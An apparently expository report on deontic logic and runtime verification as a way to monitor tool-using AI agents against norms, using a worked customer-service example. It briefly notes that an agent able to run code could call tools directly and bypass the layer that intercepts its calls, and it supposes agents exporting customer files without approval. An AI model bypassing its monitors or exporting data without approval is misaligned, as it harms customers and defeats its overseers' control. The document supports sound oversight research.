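# Achievement, Maintenance and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations as Runtime Specifications for AI Agents

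## What does it mean to check an AI agent against a norm?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Writers in the Islamic world were already comparing obligation with necessity in the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), and the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it a full part of modern symbolic logic in 1951. Runtime verification is a much younger field of computer science, in which programs observe a running system and report whether it meets its specification. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) traces the field under that name to a workshop founded in 2001.

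Checking an AI agent against a norm means using a program to find out whether the agent keeps the rules it has been given. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) calls this norm monitoring. It describes a norm as an expected behaviour in a social setting, and monitoring as determining whether an individual adheres to a set of norms.

### Agents, traces and logs

Current AI agents are language models connected to tools. The model receives a task in ordinary language and chooses what to do one step at a time. At each step it may write a message or issue a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something such as run a database query, send an email or execute code. The model reads the result of the call before choosing the next step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service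 agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a response, checks the draft against a policy and sends it.

Kaptein and colleagues model an agent's run as a finite sequence of steps, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), in which each step has a type, an input and an output. A step may be a call to a language model, a call to an external tool, or a delegation to another agent, which produces its own sequence. A human approval also counts as a step, so a later check can look for it. The same agent can take different paths on the same task in different runs, and they have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

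The order of the steps matters because many rules concern combinations of steps. Reading a customer database is harmless in itself, and so is emailing an outside address. But an outside email that follows a database read may be a leak, and inspecting either step alone wouldn't reveal it.

In this report, a *trace* is the sequence of an agent's actions and their results, in the order they happened, and a *log* is the record of a trace. OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation uses "trace" more loosely to mean the record itself, which includes the model's responses, the tool calls and their arguments, the work delegated to other agents, the timing of each step, and the result of a tool call "when available". We use two words because, as that qualification suggests, a log can leave out things that happened. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft of a proposed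 common format for agent logs, makes the contents of messages optional and lets users filter or shorten them. Somebody who reads such a log may learn that the agent sent the customer a message at a certain hour but not whether the message acknowledged a complaint.

A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace or a log and reports a *verdict* on some requirement. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) similarly defines it as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. In the simplest case the verdict is yes or no. A third value is useful because an agent may still be working when the monitor reports, so from here on we use the verdicts "met", "violated" and "undecided".

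Someone has to decide which events a monitor will look for before it can run, and Bartocci and colleagues count this choice as part of writing the specification. Suppose a rule concerns the export of customer files, and the designer defines an export as a call to the tool named "export". If an agent instead pastes the contents of a file into an email, the monitor won't detect an export.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

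Deontic logicians usually take one notion as basic and define the others from it. Write OB p for "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then gives the standard definitions, in which ¬ means "not":

- p is impermissible, or prohibited, when its negation is obligatory: IM p = OB ¬p.
- p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory: PE p = ¬OB ¬p.

A prohibition on exporting a file is an obligation not to export it, and the agent has permission to export the file when it has no such obligation.

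The OASIS *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0*, a standard format for writing legal rules so that computers can process them, defines obligation and prohibition in terms of violation. An obligation binds its bearer to a state or an act and is violated if the bearer does not bring it about, while a prohibition is violated if the bearer does. The specification also distinguishes weak permission, the absence of any obligation or prohibition to the contrary, from strong permission, an exception to an obligation or prohibition that would otherwise apply. If no rule mentions reading a customer's file, the agent has weak permission to read it. If a rule forbids exports in general and a supervisor approves one, the agent has strong permission for that export.

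An agent is free to use a permission or not, so it cannot violate one. A monitor that looks for violations therefore has nothing to check in a permission alone. But permissions switch off prohibitions, so the monitor must track which permissions the agent holds at each moment to apply those prohibitions correctly.

### How a norm differs from a constraint

In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the corresponding principle for obligation, if OB p then p, is false because people violate their obligations. Norms differ in this way from most of the constraints that programmers write. A database with an integrity constraint rejects an update that would break it. An agent without permission to use the email tool cannot send email through it. When such a constraint works, the forbidden state never arises, so the designer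 doesn't need to specify what should happen in it.

Research on multi-agent systems, which are groups of interacting autonomous programs, calls the two approaches *regimentation* and *enforcement*. Regimentation makes violation impossible by controlling the agent directly. Enforcement leaves the agent able to violate the norm but attaches consequences to doing so. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions for such systems, illustrates enforcement with a railway. A passenger should buy a ticket before boarding. A passenger who boards without one should pay a fine, and if they refuse, the guard should put them off the train. The journey continues despite the violations, and each violation creates a new duty, the last of which falls on the guard. LegalRuleML represents such chains with a "suborder list", in which each entry applies once the bearer has violated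 all the entries before it.

One argument for making it possible for agents to break norms is that some situations call for exceptions. *Governing Governance* mentions a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency, and *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) adds that an agent may do better to break a norm that conflicts with an important goal or a more important norm. This argument is not very persuasive for a company's customer-service agent. Few companies want their software to weigh customers' privacy against its other goals, and a company that could reliably block every unapproved export would presumably do so.

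Two practical reasons are stronger. First, blocking does little about omissions. An operator can refuse an export, but there is no tool call to refuse when an agent fails to answer a complaint. Second, blocking only works on actions that pass through the block. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent able to write and run code could in principle call a tool's interface directly and bypass whatever layer intercepts its calls. Where operators cannot prevent every violation, somebody has to watch for violations, which is also the reason Dastani and colleagues give for monitoring. Somebody also has to decide in advance what the agent must do after a violation.

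### Checking a design, a live run or a log

An engineer can check a system against a norm before it runs, while it runs, or afterwards.

The best-known automatic technique for checking a system beforehand is *model checking*. The engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, and a program determines whether every possible run of the model satisfies the requirement. A monitor checks only whether one observed run satisfies it. In Leucker and Schallhart's formal-language terms, model checking determines whether one set of sequences is contained in another, while monitoring determines whether a single sequence belongs to a set, which often takes less computation.

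Monitoring covers only the runs it observes, so finding no violation today gives no assurance about tomorrow's run. Model checking does give such assurance, but only about the model, and for an agent driven by a large language model, nobody has a model that is both faithful and small enough to check. Kaptein and colleagues blame the agent's non-determinism, arguing that there is no single behaviour to verify. That seems slightly wrong, because model checkers routinely handle non-deterministic systems. The obstacle is the lack of a usable description of what the agent might do. Monitoring needs no such description and works on systems whose internals are unknown.

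*Online* monitoring means watching a run while it is in progress. The monitor processes each event as it arrives and should not have to reread the whole history every time. If it sits between the agent and its tools, it can also check a proposed action before the action takes effect. One example policy from Kaptein and colleagues does this when a high-risk agent proposes an external action. It checks the earlier steps for a human approval and reports a violation if there is none. As they state it, the rule is rather permissive, since one approval of anything would allow every later external action.

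Duties to act need different treatment because no event marks the passing of a deadline. A monitor that runs only when the agent acts will detect a missed deadline at the agent's next action, or never if the agent doesn't act again, so an online monitor for such duties needs a clock.

Auditing a log is *offline* monitoring. The auditor can move back and forth through the record and take as long as necessary, but can no longer prevent anything. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as a fallback, but it is the only option for an organisation that uses another company's agent and receives only logs. The type of record also matters. OpenAI builds its traces after each turn of the agent's work ends, which suits an audit, and supplies a separate stream of events while the agent is working.

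### The temporal operators

The rules in question speak about order and time, and the usual notation for them is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences. A formula of LTL is true or false at a position in a trace. Four operators are enough for now, with p and q standing for any statements:

- **Always**, □p: p holds at the present position and at every later one.
- **Eventually**, ◇p: p holds at the present position or at some later one.
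- **Until**, p U q: q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position from the present one up to, but not including, that one.
- **Once in the past**, ◆p: p holds at the present position or held at some earlier one.

Always and eventually can each be defined using the other. The formula □p is equivalent to ¬◇¬p, which means there is no later moment at which p fails. Many authors write G for □ and F for ◇.

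Plain LTL can express the order of events but not the hours or days between them. Timed versions of the logic add bounds to the operators, so that ◇≤48 p means that p holds at some point within the next 48 hours, and □≤48 p means that p holds throughout them. Without a bound, a monitor could never detect a violation of a rule that the agent must eventually acknowledge a complaint, because every log it checks is finite and the acknowledgement might still come.

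### A customer-service agent under four norms

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent under four norms. Each appears below in words and then as a formula, where c stands for any complaint, f for any customer file, ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then".

- **A**: acknowledge a complaint within 48 hours.
 □(complaint(c) → ◇≤48 acknowledge(c))
- **M**: never export a customer file without earlier approval for that file.
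 □(export(f) → ◆approve(f))
- **C**: after an unapproved export, notify the data officer and delete the copy within 24 hours.
 □((export(f) ∧ ¬◆approve(f)) → (◇≤24 notify(f) ∧ ◇≤24 delete(f)))
- **K**: keep the copy of an approved export for 30 days, which is 720 hours.
 □((export(f) ∧ ◆approve(f)) → □≤720 ¬delete(f))

The formulas describe the traces in which the agent complies. They contain no symbol for obligation, and logicians dispute whether that is good enough.

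Norm M could also use "until", as ¬export(f) U approve(f). Leucker and Schallhart write a rule of the same form, that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. But "until", as defined above, requires the approval to arrive eventually, so an agent that never asked for approval and never exported anything would fail. A variant called weak until drops that requirement, and the version with ◆ doesn't have it either. The ◆ version also makes clear that one approval covers every later export of the same file, so a company that wants a fresh approval each time needs a stricter norm.

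Every export is either approved beforehand or not, so exactly one of C and K applies to it. C requires the agent to delete the copy, while K forbids the agent from deleting it.

All the entries in the agent's log below concern the same customer, complaint and file. We assume for now that the log is complete and accurate.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Customer complains |
| 3 | Supervisor approves export of the file |
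| 5 | Agent exports the file |
| 20 | Agent notifies the data officer |
| 30 | Agent acknowledges the complaint |
| 60 | Log ends; no deletion recorded |

The agent has complied so far. It acknowledged the complaint 18 hours before the deadline, which settles norm A for this complaint. The approval came two hours before the export, so the export did not violate M, although exporting another file next week still could. C never came into force because its condition never arose. The agent therefore had no duty to notify the data officer when it did so at hour 20, and a monitor should not count the notification for or against it. K came into force at hour 5 and binds the agent until hour 725. The copy still exists at hour 60, so the agent has not violated K, but the verdict is undecided because 665 hours remain.

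If the approval at hour 3 is removed and the rest of the log stays the same, the verdict on A does not change. The agent violates M at hour 5, and a later approval could not undo this, because M requires an earlier one. The violation brings C into force with a deadline at hour 29. The agent notifies the data officer at hour 20 but does not delete the copy by hour 29, so it violates C, which requires both. A monitor with a clock can report this at hour 29, while one that waits for the next event will report it at hour 30, when the agent acknowledges the complaint. K, which obliged the agent to keep the copy in the original log, never applies here, and C obliges the agent to delete that same copy.

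## When does each kind of obligation count as violated?

A monitor can report an unapproved export as soon as it happens, but it cannot report an unanswered complaint until the 48-hour deadline passes. Researchers in business process compliance, who check a company's procedures against laws, contracts and internal policies, have worked out such differences between obligations in the most detail. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn's 2016 classification suits monitoring well because it defines each kind of obligation by the traces that violate it.

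### What is required and what is true

The definitions identify violations by comparing the sets given by two functions. Force(t, n) is the set of obligations in force at step n of trace t, and Ann(t, n), short for "annotation", is the set of facts at that step. Both sets contain *literals*, which are simple statements or their negations. If "acknowledge complaint" is in Force(t, 4), the agent has a duty at step 4 to acknowledge the complaint. If the same literal is in Ann(t, 6), the acknowledgement is a fact at step 6. A prohibition on p appears in Force as ¬p.

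Hashmi and colleagues deliberately leave open how to fill the sets, which is much of the difficulty. Their main example is the complaint-handling policy of a land management authority in New South Wales, which requires staff to treat complaints fairly, not disadvantage people for complaining, and keep their information confidential. Hashmi and colleagues list all three duties as unfulfilled in a sample run, because they lack information about what the duties mean in terms of the process.

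The definitions depend only on whether a literal is in Ann, so an unrecorded fact has the same effect as a false one. This causes trouble for prohibitions, because logs record exports but not each moment at which the agent refrained from exporting. To apply the definitions to a log, one must assume that whatever the log omits did not happen, and add ¬export(f) to Ann at every step without a logged export.

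### At one step, at least once, or throughout

A *punctual* obligation o is in force at a single step n, and the agent violates it if o ∉ Ann(t, n). For example, Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code of 2012 requires a supplier to acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone.

Other obligations are *persistent*, meaning that they stay in force over an unbroken run of steps from n to m. Within these, Hashmi and colleagues distinguish achievement from maintenance:

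- The agent violates an **achievement obligation** if o ∉ Ann(t, k) for every step k from n to m. The same Australian code gives suppliers two working days to acknowledge a complaint sent by email.
- The agent violates a **maintenance obligation** if o ∉ Ann(t, k) for at least one step k from n to m. Under the code, a supplier that knows a complaint about a disputed amount is unresolved may not take credit management action over that amount.

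The second formula corrects an error in the journal version, which prints o ∈ Ann(t, k). Under that condition, a supplier would violate the duty by complying with it. According to the explanation below the journal's formula, the supplier violates the duty by failing to comply at even one task in the interval.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) examines whether temporal logic can represent norms. It first considers writing achievement obligations with the operator "eventually" and maintenance obligations with "always".

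The two kinds of persistent obligation also differ in when the outcome becomes known. Fulfilment of an achievement obligation becomes known as soon as the agent acts, but violation becomes known only at m, because the agent may still fulfil the obligation at the last permitted step. Violation of a maintenance obligation becomes known at the first lapse, but nobody can confirm compliance before m.

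Punctual obligations are awkward to apply to anything that acts in steps. In the sample run from New South Wales, a customer complains orally, so staff must acknowledge the complaint immediately. The duty comes into force at step 4, but the acknowledgement does not appear among the facts until step 6. Hashmi and colleagues call the run compliant with this rule, although by their own definition of a punctual obligation the run violates it at step 4.

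*Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, adopts definitions under which an agent whose deadline has already arrived inevitably violates the obligation, because it needs time to decide and act. A language-model agent that receives a complaint at one step can reply at the next step at the earliest. A company that wants an "immediate" acknowledgement should therefore set a short deadline, such as one minute or the agent's next message.

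### Early and late fulfilment

An agent sometimes does what an achievement obligation requires before the obligation applies. The obligation is *preemptive* if early fulfilment counts and *non-preemptive* if it doesn't. A preemptive obligation is violated if the agent doesn't fulfil it at any step up to m, including the steps before n.

Australian consumer credit law contains a preemptive obligation. A credit provider must give the debtor a copy of the contract within 14 days of making the contract, unless the provider has already given the debtor a copy to keep. The duty to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it.

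The distinction only works if facts can lapse. In the sample run, staff give reasons for a decision, the customer is dissatisfied, and a senior colleague makes a second decision that needs its own reasons. Under Ann, facts normally carry forward from step to step, so Hashmi and colleagues remove "provide reasons" from the set of facts when the complaint is escalated again. Otherwise, the old reasons would have fulfilled the new duty as soon as it arose. A monitor can avoid this problem by checking for events, each of which belongs to a single step, instead of an accumulated list of everything that has happened.

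Some obligations still bind the agent after the deadline has passed, and others do not. Dignum and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which is pointless to submit late, with a traffic fine, which the driver still has to pay. Hashmi and colleagues call the second type *perdurant*. Such an obligation is in force from n to m, with a deadline d in between. If o ∉ Ann(t, k) for every k up to d, the agent has violated the obligation and must still fulfil it, usually along with a penalty. (This condition is for preemptive obligations. For non-preemptive ones, k starts at n.) Hashmi and colleagues read the Australian rule on complaints as perdurant because its general clause requires suppliers to acknowledge complaints and its sub-clauses set the time limits.

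| Kind of obligation | Violated if o is absent from Ann at | Violation known | Fulfilment known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | step n | at n | at n |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | every step from n to m | at m | when o first holds from n onwards |
| Achievement, preemptive | every step up to m | at m | at n if o held earlier, otherwise when o first holds |
| Perdurant achievement (preemptive) | every step up to d | at d, with the duty still in force | as for preemptive |
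| Maintenance | any step from n to m | at that step | at m |

A late act should not erase a violation, but a definition can imply that it does. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) concerns GUCON, a framework for data-use policies. It defines an obligation as violated at time t if its condition holds, its deadline has passed and the knowledge base contains no performance of the required action. Read literally, this means that late performance ends the violation, so an auditor who checked at hour 60 would find nothing wrong with an agent that acknowledged a complaint late, at hour 55. Under the definition of Hashmi and colleagues, the violation at d stays in the trace whatever the agent does later.

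### Why duties to act need deadlines

*A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) gives the usual argument for deadlines through an example. A norm requires a seller to hand out a receipt once the buyer has paid, but does not specify when. The seller can always promise to do it later, so nobody can ever accuse the seller of a violation, and the seller has little reason to act. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore write a norm as a triple (c, φ, ttf). If the condition c holds now, the agent must achieve φ before the time to fulfil, ttf, has passed. The receipt norm becomes (paid, receipt, 1), with time counted in days.

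Other formal work makes the deadline part of the violation condition. In *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020), an achievement obligation has a required content, a trigger and a deadline, and it can fail only once the deadline has arrived. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* states the consequence, which is that an obligation with no deadline is never violated.

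People still write such obligations. The New South Wales policy tells staff to aim to resolve complaints at "the earliest opportunity". Hashmi and colleagues classify this as an achievement obligation that remains in force until staff resolve the complaint, and they concede that the wording is too vague to set a time limit.

What, then, does an obligation without a deadline amount to? Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, and the same four researchers in *Meeting the Deadline*, study the duty to bring about one condition, ρ, before another condition, δ, becomes true. In the latter paper they set out three possible views of a δ that never becomes true:

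- There can be no such obligation.
- The obligation exists but is void, since the moment for judging it never comes.
- The agent must still bring about ρ at some time, however distant.

The third view probably fits ordinary moral intuition best, but under it a monitor has nothing to report. The first view is the most useful for someone writing norms for an agent, because it justifies rejecting a duty to act until its author adds a deadline.

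Some deadlines may never arrive, because a deadline can be an event, as when the seller must hand over the receipt before the buyer leaves the shop. If the norm were "acknowledge a complaint before closing it", an agent could avoid violating it by never closing complaints. Clock deadlines avoid this problem. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk include a formal constraint, which they call progress, that time eventually passes every given point, so every clock deadline arrives.

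A duty to act that has no deadline can still be violated by making fulfilment impossible. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) deals with *commitments*, which are obligations that one agent (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor). A commitment to achieve something counts as violated if the debtor cancels it after its condition has come true, or if its content becomes false forever. The seller who burns the receipt book and dissolves the company has arguably violated the duty in this second way. The claim that a seller without a deadline can never violate the norm is therefore a little too strong. This makes little difference for monitoring, since a monitor can rarely establish from a log that something can never happen.

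Even a clock deadline needs a rule for when the clock starts. If a fire alarm obliges people to leave within 10 minutes and keeps ringing, the deadline should not move with every ring. But if somebody announces over a loudspeaker that everyone has 10 minutes to leave, then repeats the announcement two minutes later, the deadline arguably does move. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk handle these cases with two relations between norms. An earlier application of a norm may *block* a later one, or a later application may *cancel* an earlier one.

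The same choice arises for norm A if a customer complains at hour 0 and sends the same complaint again at hour 40. Blocking is clearly better here, because if the second message cancels the first, the agent has until hour 88, and a customer who keeps repeating the complaint would keep giving the agent more time.

A definition that refers only to missed deadlines has a different flaw, which Dignum and colleagues found in their own first attempt. It held that an agent is obliged to achieve ρ before δ if, in every possible future, reaching δ without having achieved ρ brings a violation. If the agent is going to achieve ρ in time anyway, no future contains a missed deadline, so the condition is trivially true and the agent counts as obliged to do whatever it was going to do. Their second definition requires that the deadline actually occur and that a violation follow if and only if the agent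 misses it. Hashmi and colleagues don't face this problem because Force lists the obligations separately from the agent's behaviour. A monitor can avoid it the same way by taking the obligations from the written norms.

### Making up for a violation

In the scheme of Hashmi and colleagues, some violations can be put right. They assign to each obligation o a set Comp(o) of further obligations, its *compensation*. The obligation o is *compensable* in a trace if Comp(o) is not empty and every obligation in it comes into force at some step. It is *compensated* if the agent has violated o and, for every o′ in Comp(o), one of the following is true:

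1. the agent has not violated o′;
2. the agent has violated o′, and o′ is itself compensated.

The second clause makes the definition recursive. Suppose an agent that exports a file without approval must delete the copy within 24 hours and, if it misses that deadline, must have an administrator wipe the disk. If the agent misses the deadline but has the disk wiped, it has compensated for the missed deletion and therefore for the export. Hashmi and colleagues mention a stricter version without the second clause, under which wiping the disk would not compensate for the export.

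If Comp(o) is empty, the definition's requirement on "every o′ in Comp(o)" is trivially true, and a violation with no remedy would count as remedied. Hashmi and colleagues don't intend this, since they state that some violations are not compensable, so the definition should apply only to compensable obligations. The first clause also assumes a finished trace. One hour after an unapproved export, the agent has not yet violated the duty to delete the copy, so a monitor that applied the clause then would report the export as compensated.

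They also don't limit when compensation may happen, so it could come before the violation, as when somebody apologises in advance. Norm C is stricter. Its 24 hours start at the export, so warning the data officer beforehand would not fulfil it.

Compensation can be a penalty or a second-best course of action. Hashmi and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a software project's deed of assignment, in which contributors who breach their warranties must indemnify the foundation that receives their code. They illustrate the second-best course with the Australian telecommunications code, which requires suppliers to resolve complaints objectively, efficiently and fairly, and to escalate them if the customer asks. Hashmi and colleagues read the escalation as compensation for a poor resolution, but that is debatable because the clause lists the two duties side by side, and a customer could reasonably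 expect both.

They use these notions to define two grades of compliance. A trace is *strongly compliant* if it contains no violation of any obligation in force, and *weakly compliant* if every violated obligation is compensated. A trace without violations meets both definitions, so weak compliance is informative only for traces that contain a violation. It also doesn't depend on how often the agent had to compensate. An agent that leaks a file every week and always cleans up afterwards gets the same grade as one that did so once, so a company would also want to know the number of violations.

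Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because of a violation, are notoriously hard to state in standard deontic logic. The classification avoids this difficulty by treating them as ordinary members of Force that take effect after the violation.

### Norms A, M and K

**Norm A**, to acknowledge a complaint within 48 hours, is a non-preemptive achievement obligation. Hashmi and colleagues measure time in steps, but the norm's deadline is in hours, so the monitor's clock has to add a step to the trace when the deadline passes.

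Neither the wording of A nor its formula determines whether the duty is perdurant. The formula is false whether the acknowledgement comes late or never comes. A company presumably wants its customers to get an answer eventually, so it should make A perdurant. It should then set a second deadline, because the duty that remains after hour 48 is an achievement obligation with no time limit. No norm in the example compensates for a late acknowledgement, so one missed deadline would leave the trace neither strongly nor weakly compliant.

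A also doesn't specify who must acknowledge the complaint. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a person who is supposed to write a paper's introduction but doesn't, so a co-author eventually writes it. Similarly, if a supervisor answers the complaint, "acknowledge complaint" is true and the duty is fulfilled under the definitions. That is fine if the company cares only about the customer, but if it is evaluating the agent, the literal should name the agent.

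**Norm M** forbids exporting a customer file without earlier approval. It is a maintenance obligation with the content ¬export(f), and it is in force until somebody approves the export of that file, which happens at hour 3 in the original log. M should be perdurant too, because a second unapproved export should also count as a violation.

If the company treats norm C as compensation for such an export, then Comp(¬export(f)) contains notifying the data officer and deleting the copy, each within 24 hours. In the version of the log without the approval, the agent notifies the officer but does not delete the copy, so the violation is not compensated and the trace is not even weakly compliant. If the agent had deleted the copy at hour 28, the trace would have been weakly compliant.

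A second unapproved export of the same file at hour 40 would be a new violation, and the notification at hour 20 should not count towards it. But the definitions identify an obligation only by its literal, which is the same for both exports. Dignum and colleagues see the same difficulty with monthly rent and propose tying each violation to a particular obligation incurred at a particular time.

**Norm K**, to keep the copy of an approved export for 30 days, is also a maintenance obligation. Its content in the formula is ¬delete(f), so the agent violates K only by deleting the copy. If the content were "the copy exists", a disk failure would also violate K.

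### Lapses that the agent repairs

Suppose the agent deletes the copy at hour 100 and restores it from a backup an hour later. Under Hashmi and colleagues' definition, the agent has violated K, because one lapse is enough. Telang and colleagues think this is too strict for many real agreements. For example, a gardener who agreed to keep a lawn green has not broken the agreement when a patch turns brown, as long as the gardener treats it. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer that agreed to keep an engine running has not broken the agreement if it repairs the engine when it wears out.

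One proposal is the *maintenance commitment*, written S(x, y, l, m, d, f). The debtor x commits to the creditor y that, once the condition l holds, x will sustain m until the discharge condition d holds. The element f is a failure condition. For a gardener contracted to keep a lawn green, l is the signing of the contract, m is a green lawn, d is the end of the contract and f is a dead lawn.

When m becomes false, the commitment moves into the Sustain state, in which the debtor is expected to restore m. If m becomes true again, the commitment returns to its previous state. The debtor violates the commitment only if f becomes true while m is false, or if the debtor cancels the commitment once l has held. For K, m could be "the copy exists" and f could be "no copy can be recovered". Under that reading, the agent that restored the copy at hour 101 did not commit a violation.

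Under Telang and colleagues' rules, a commitment in the Sustain state becomes satisfied if the discharge condition arrives, even if m was never restored. A gardener could let the lawn go brown in June, ignore it, and still satisfy the commitment when the contract ends in December, as long as the grass isn't dead. The duty to restore m is in effect an achievement obligation without a deadline, so it has the same problem as the seller's duty to hand out a receipt. Adding a time limit to f fixes this, for instance by making K fail once the copy has been missing for 24 hours.

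Norm M needs no such tolerance, because nobody can undo a disclosure once an outsider has read the file. Setting f to the negation of m roughly recovers the strict maintenance obligation, so one set of norms can use both approaches.

The choice also determines which secondary duties arise. Telang and colleagues count a homeowner who misses a mortgage payment and later pays it with a penalty as having kept the commitment. For Hashmi and colleagues, the homeowner violated an obligation and compensated for it, which makes the trace weakly compliant. A norm that applies "after a violation" would therefore come into force only under Hashmi and colleagues' definition. Anyone writing a contrary-to-duty norm for an agent must therefore first decide whether a repaired lapse in the primary duty counts as a violation.

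## Why are duties that follow a violation hard to state in logic?

Norm C requires an agent that has exported a customer file without approval to notify the data officer and delete the copy. Rules like this are easy to understand, but logicians have argued for more than sixty years over how to express them in logic, because the most natural logic of obligation turns many of them into contradictions.

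### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

That logic is *standard deontic logic* (SDL). A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and SDL picks out some worlds as ideal, meaning that everyone in them does what they ought to do. OB p is true if p is true in every ideal world. Three principles of SDL matter here, all of which appear in the summary by Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*:

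- **Distribution**: OB(p → q) → (OB p → OB q).
- **No conflicts**: OB p → ¬OB ¬p. In other words, p and ¬p are never both obligatory.
- **Inheritance**: if p logically implies q, then OB p implies OB q.

The principle of no conflicts holds because SDL assumes that there is at least one ideal world, and p cannot be both true and false in it. Inheritance means, for example, that an agent obliged to send an encrypted email is also obliged to send an email.

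Standard deontic logic (SDL) defines every obligation by what happens in ideal worlds, where nobody violates anything. In those worlds, nobody apologizes for a broken promise or deletes a leaked file, so SDL has difficulty expressing duties that arise only after a violation.

### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example in 1963. It has four sentences, which Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, translate into SDL as follows:

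1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. OB go
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he lets them know he is coming. OB(go → tell)
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬go → OB ¬tell
4. Jones doesn't go. ¬go

The sentences seem perfectly consistent, but a contradiction follows in four steps:

5. OB go → OB tell (from 2, by distribution)
6. OB tell (from 1 and 5)
7. OB ¬tell (from 3 and 4)
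8. OB tell ∧ OB ¬tell (from 6 and 7), which the principle of no conflicts rules out.

In the translation, the obligation covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half of the conditional in line 3. Giving both lines the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains.

Suppose we write line 2 as go → OB tell. In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so both this formula and go → OB ¬tell follow from the fact that Jones doesn't go.

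Suppose instead that line 3 is OB(¬go → ¬tell). Jones goes in every ideal world, so ¬go is false and the conditional is true in all of them, and line 3 follows from line 1. But OB(¬go → tell) follows for the same reason, as does every other instruction for what Jones should do if he stays at home. Similarly, a company's ban on unapproved exports would imply both an instruction for its agent to delete the copy after such an export and an instruction to publish it.

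Another option is to allow conflicting obligations, but in SDL and its close relatives a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Allowing conflicts also leaves a problem called the *pragmatic oddity*. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't. You break the promise. SDL then implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. These duties don't contradict each other, but nobody who made the promise agreed to do both.

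### Violations that coincide with the secondary duty

James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer (1984) requires even fewer assumptions. Smith ought not to kill, but if he does kill, he ought to kill gently. Suppose Smith kills. Then he ought to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, so by inheritance Smith ought to kill.

Norms M and C have the same problem if we write them in SDL without times. After an unapproved export, the agent ought to delete the exported copy. It can only delete that copy if the export happened, so SDL implies that the agent ought to have made the export that M forbids.

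Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, think that a logic of duties must keep at least a restricted form of inheritance, even though inheritance can seem to cause the difficulty, because someone who is told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. Similarly, an agent that may not export a file must be able to infer that it may not export it by email.

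Their own example comes from the rules for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. As with gentle murder, the violation and the secondary duty concern the same moment, because an owner with a white fence obeys the second rule while breaking the first. The example also defeats a proposal to separate the circumstances of a duty from the act it requires, since having a fence and having a white fence are both states. Gentle murder raises the same problem because killing and killing gently are both acts.

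A company could easily write such a norm for an agent, for example by forbidding unapproved exports but requiring that any unapproved export be encrypted. Unlike norm C, this norm leaves the agent nothing to do after the violation, because the export has already been made with or without encryption.

### Ranking the worlds that are less than ideal

Prakken and Sergot attribute the difficulty to SDL having only two grades of world, ideal and non-ideal, whereas "if you kill, kill gently" compares non-ideal worlds with each other. Bengt Hansson (1969) and David Lewis (1974) developed logics with more grades. These logics use a *dyadic* obligation, which takes two statements, so OB(q | p) means that q is obligatory given p. With worlds ordered from better to worse, it is true if p is possible and q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. (This assumes that there are best ones, but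 the definition can be modified to avoid that assumption.) Plain OB q means that q holds in the best worlds overall.

In the cottage example, worlds without a fence rank highest, followed by worlds with a white fence and then worlds with a fence of another colour. The best worlds have no fence, so OB ¬fence is true. The best worlds with a fence have a white one, so OB(white | fence) is also true. No contradiction follows, even if there is a fence.

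The drawback is that a conditional duty no longer yields a plain duty when its condition comes true. OB(white | fence) and the presence of a fence do not imply that there ought to be a white fence. If they did, inheritance would bring the contradiction back. Prakken and Sergot respond that the plain duty does follow once the condition is *settled*, meaning true in every world that is still possible. Nothing can undo a broken promise, so the duty to apologise for it applies without qualification.

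An agent's decision doesn't settle anything in this sense. Carmo and Jones (2002) proposed a logic in which a person who has decided to break a promise has an "actual" obligation to apologise and only an "ideal" one to keep the promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes obligations too easy to escape, since the person could still change their mind. So an AI agent whose plan includes an unapproved export is still bound by norm M, and the monitor should not switch to norm C when it reads the plan.

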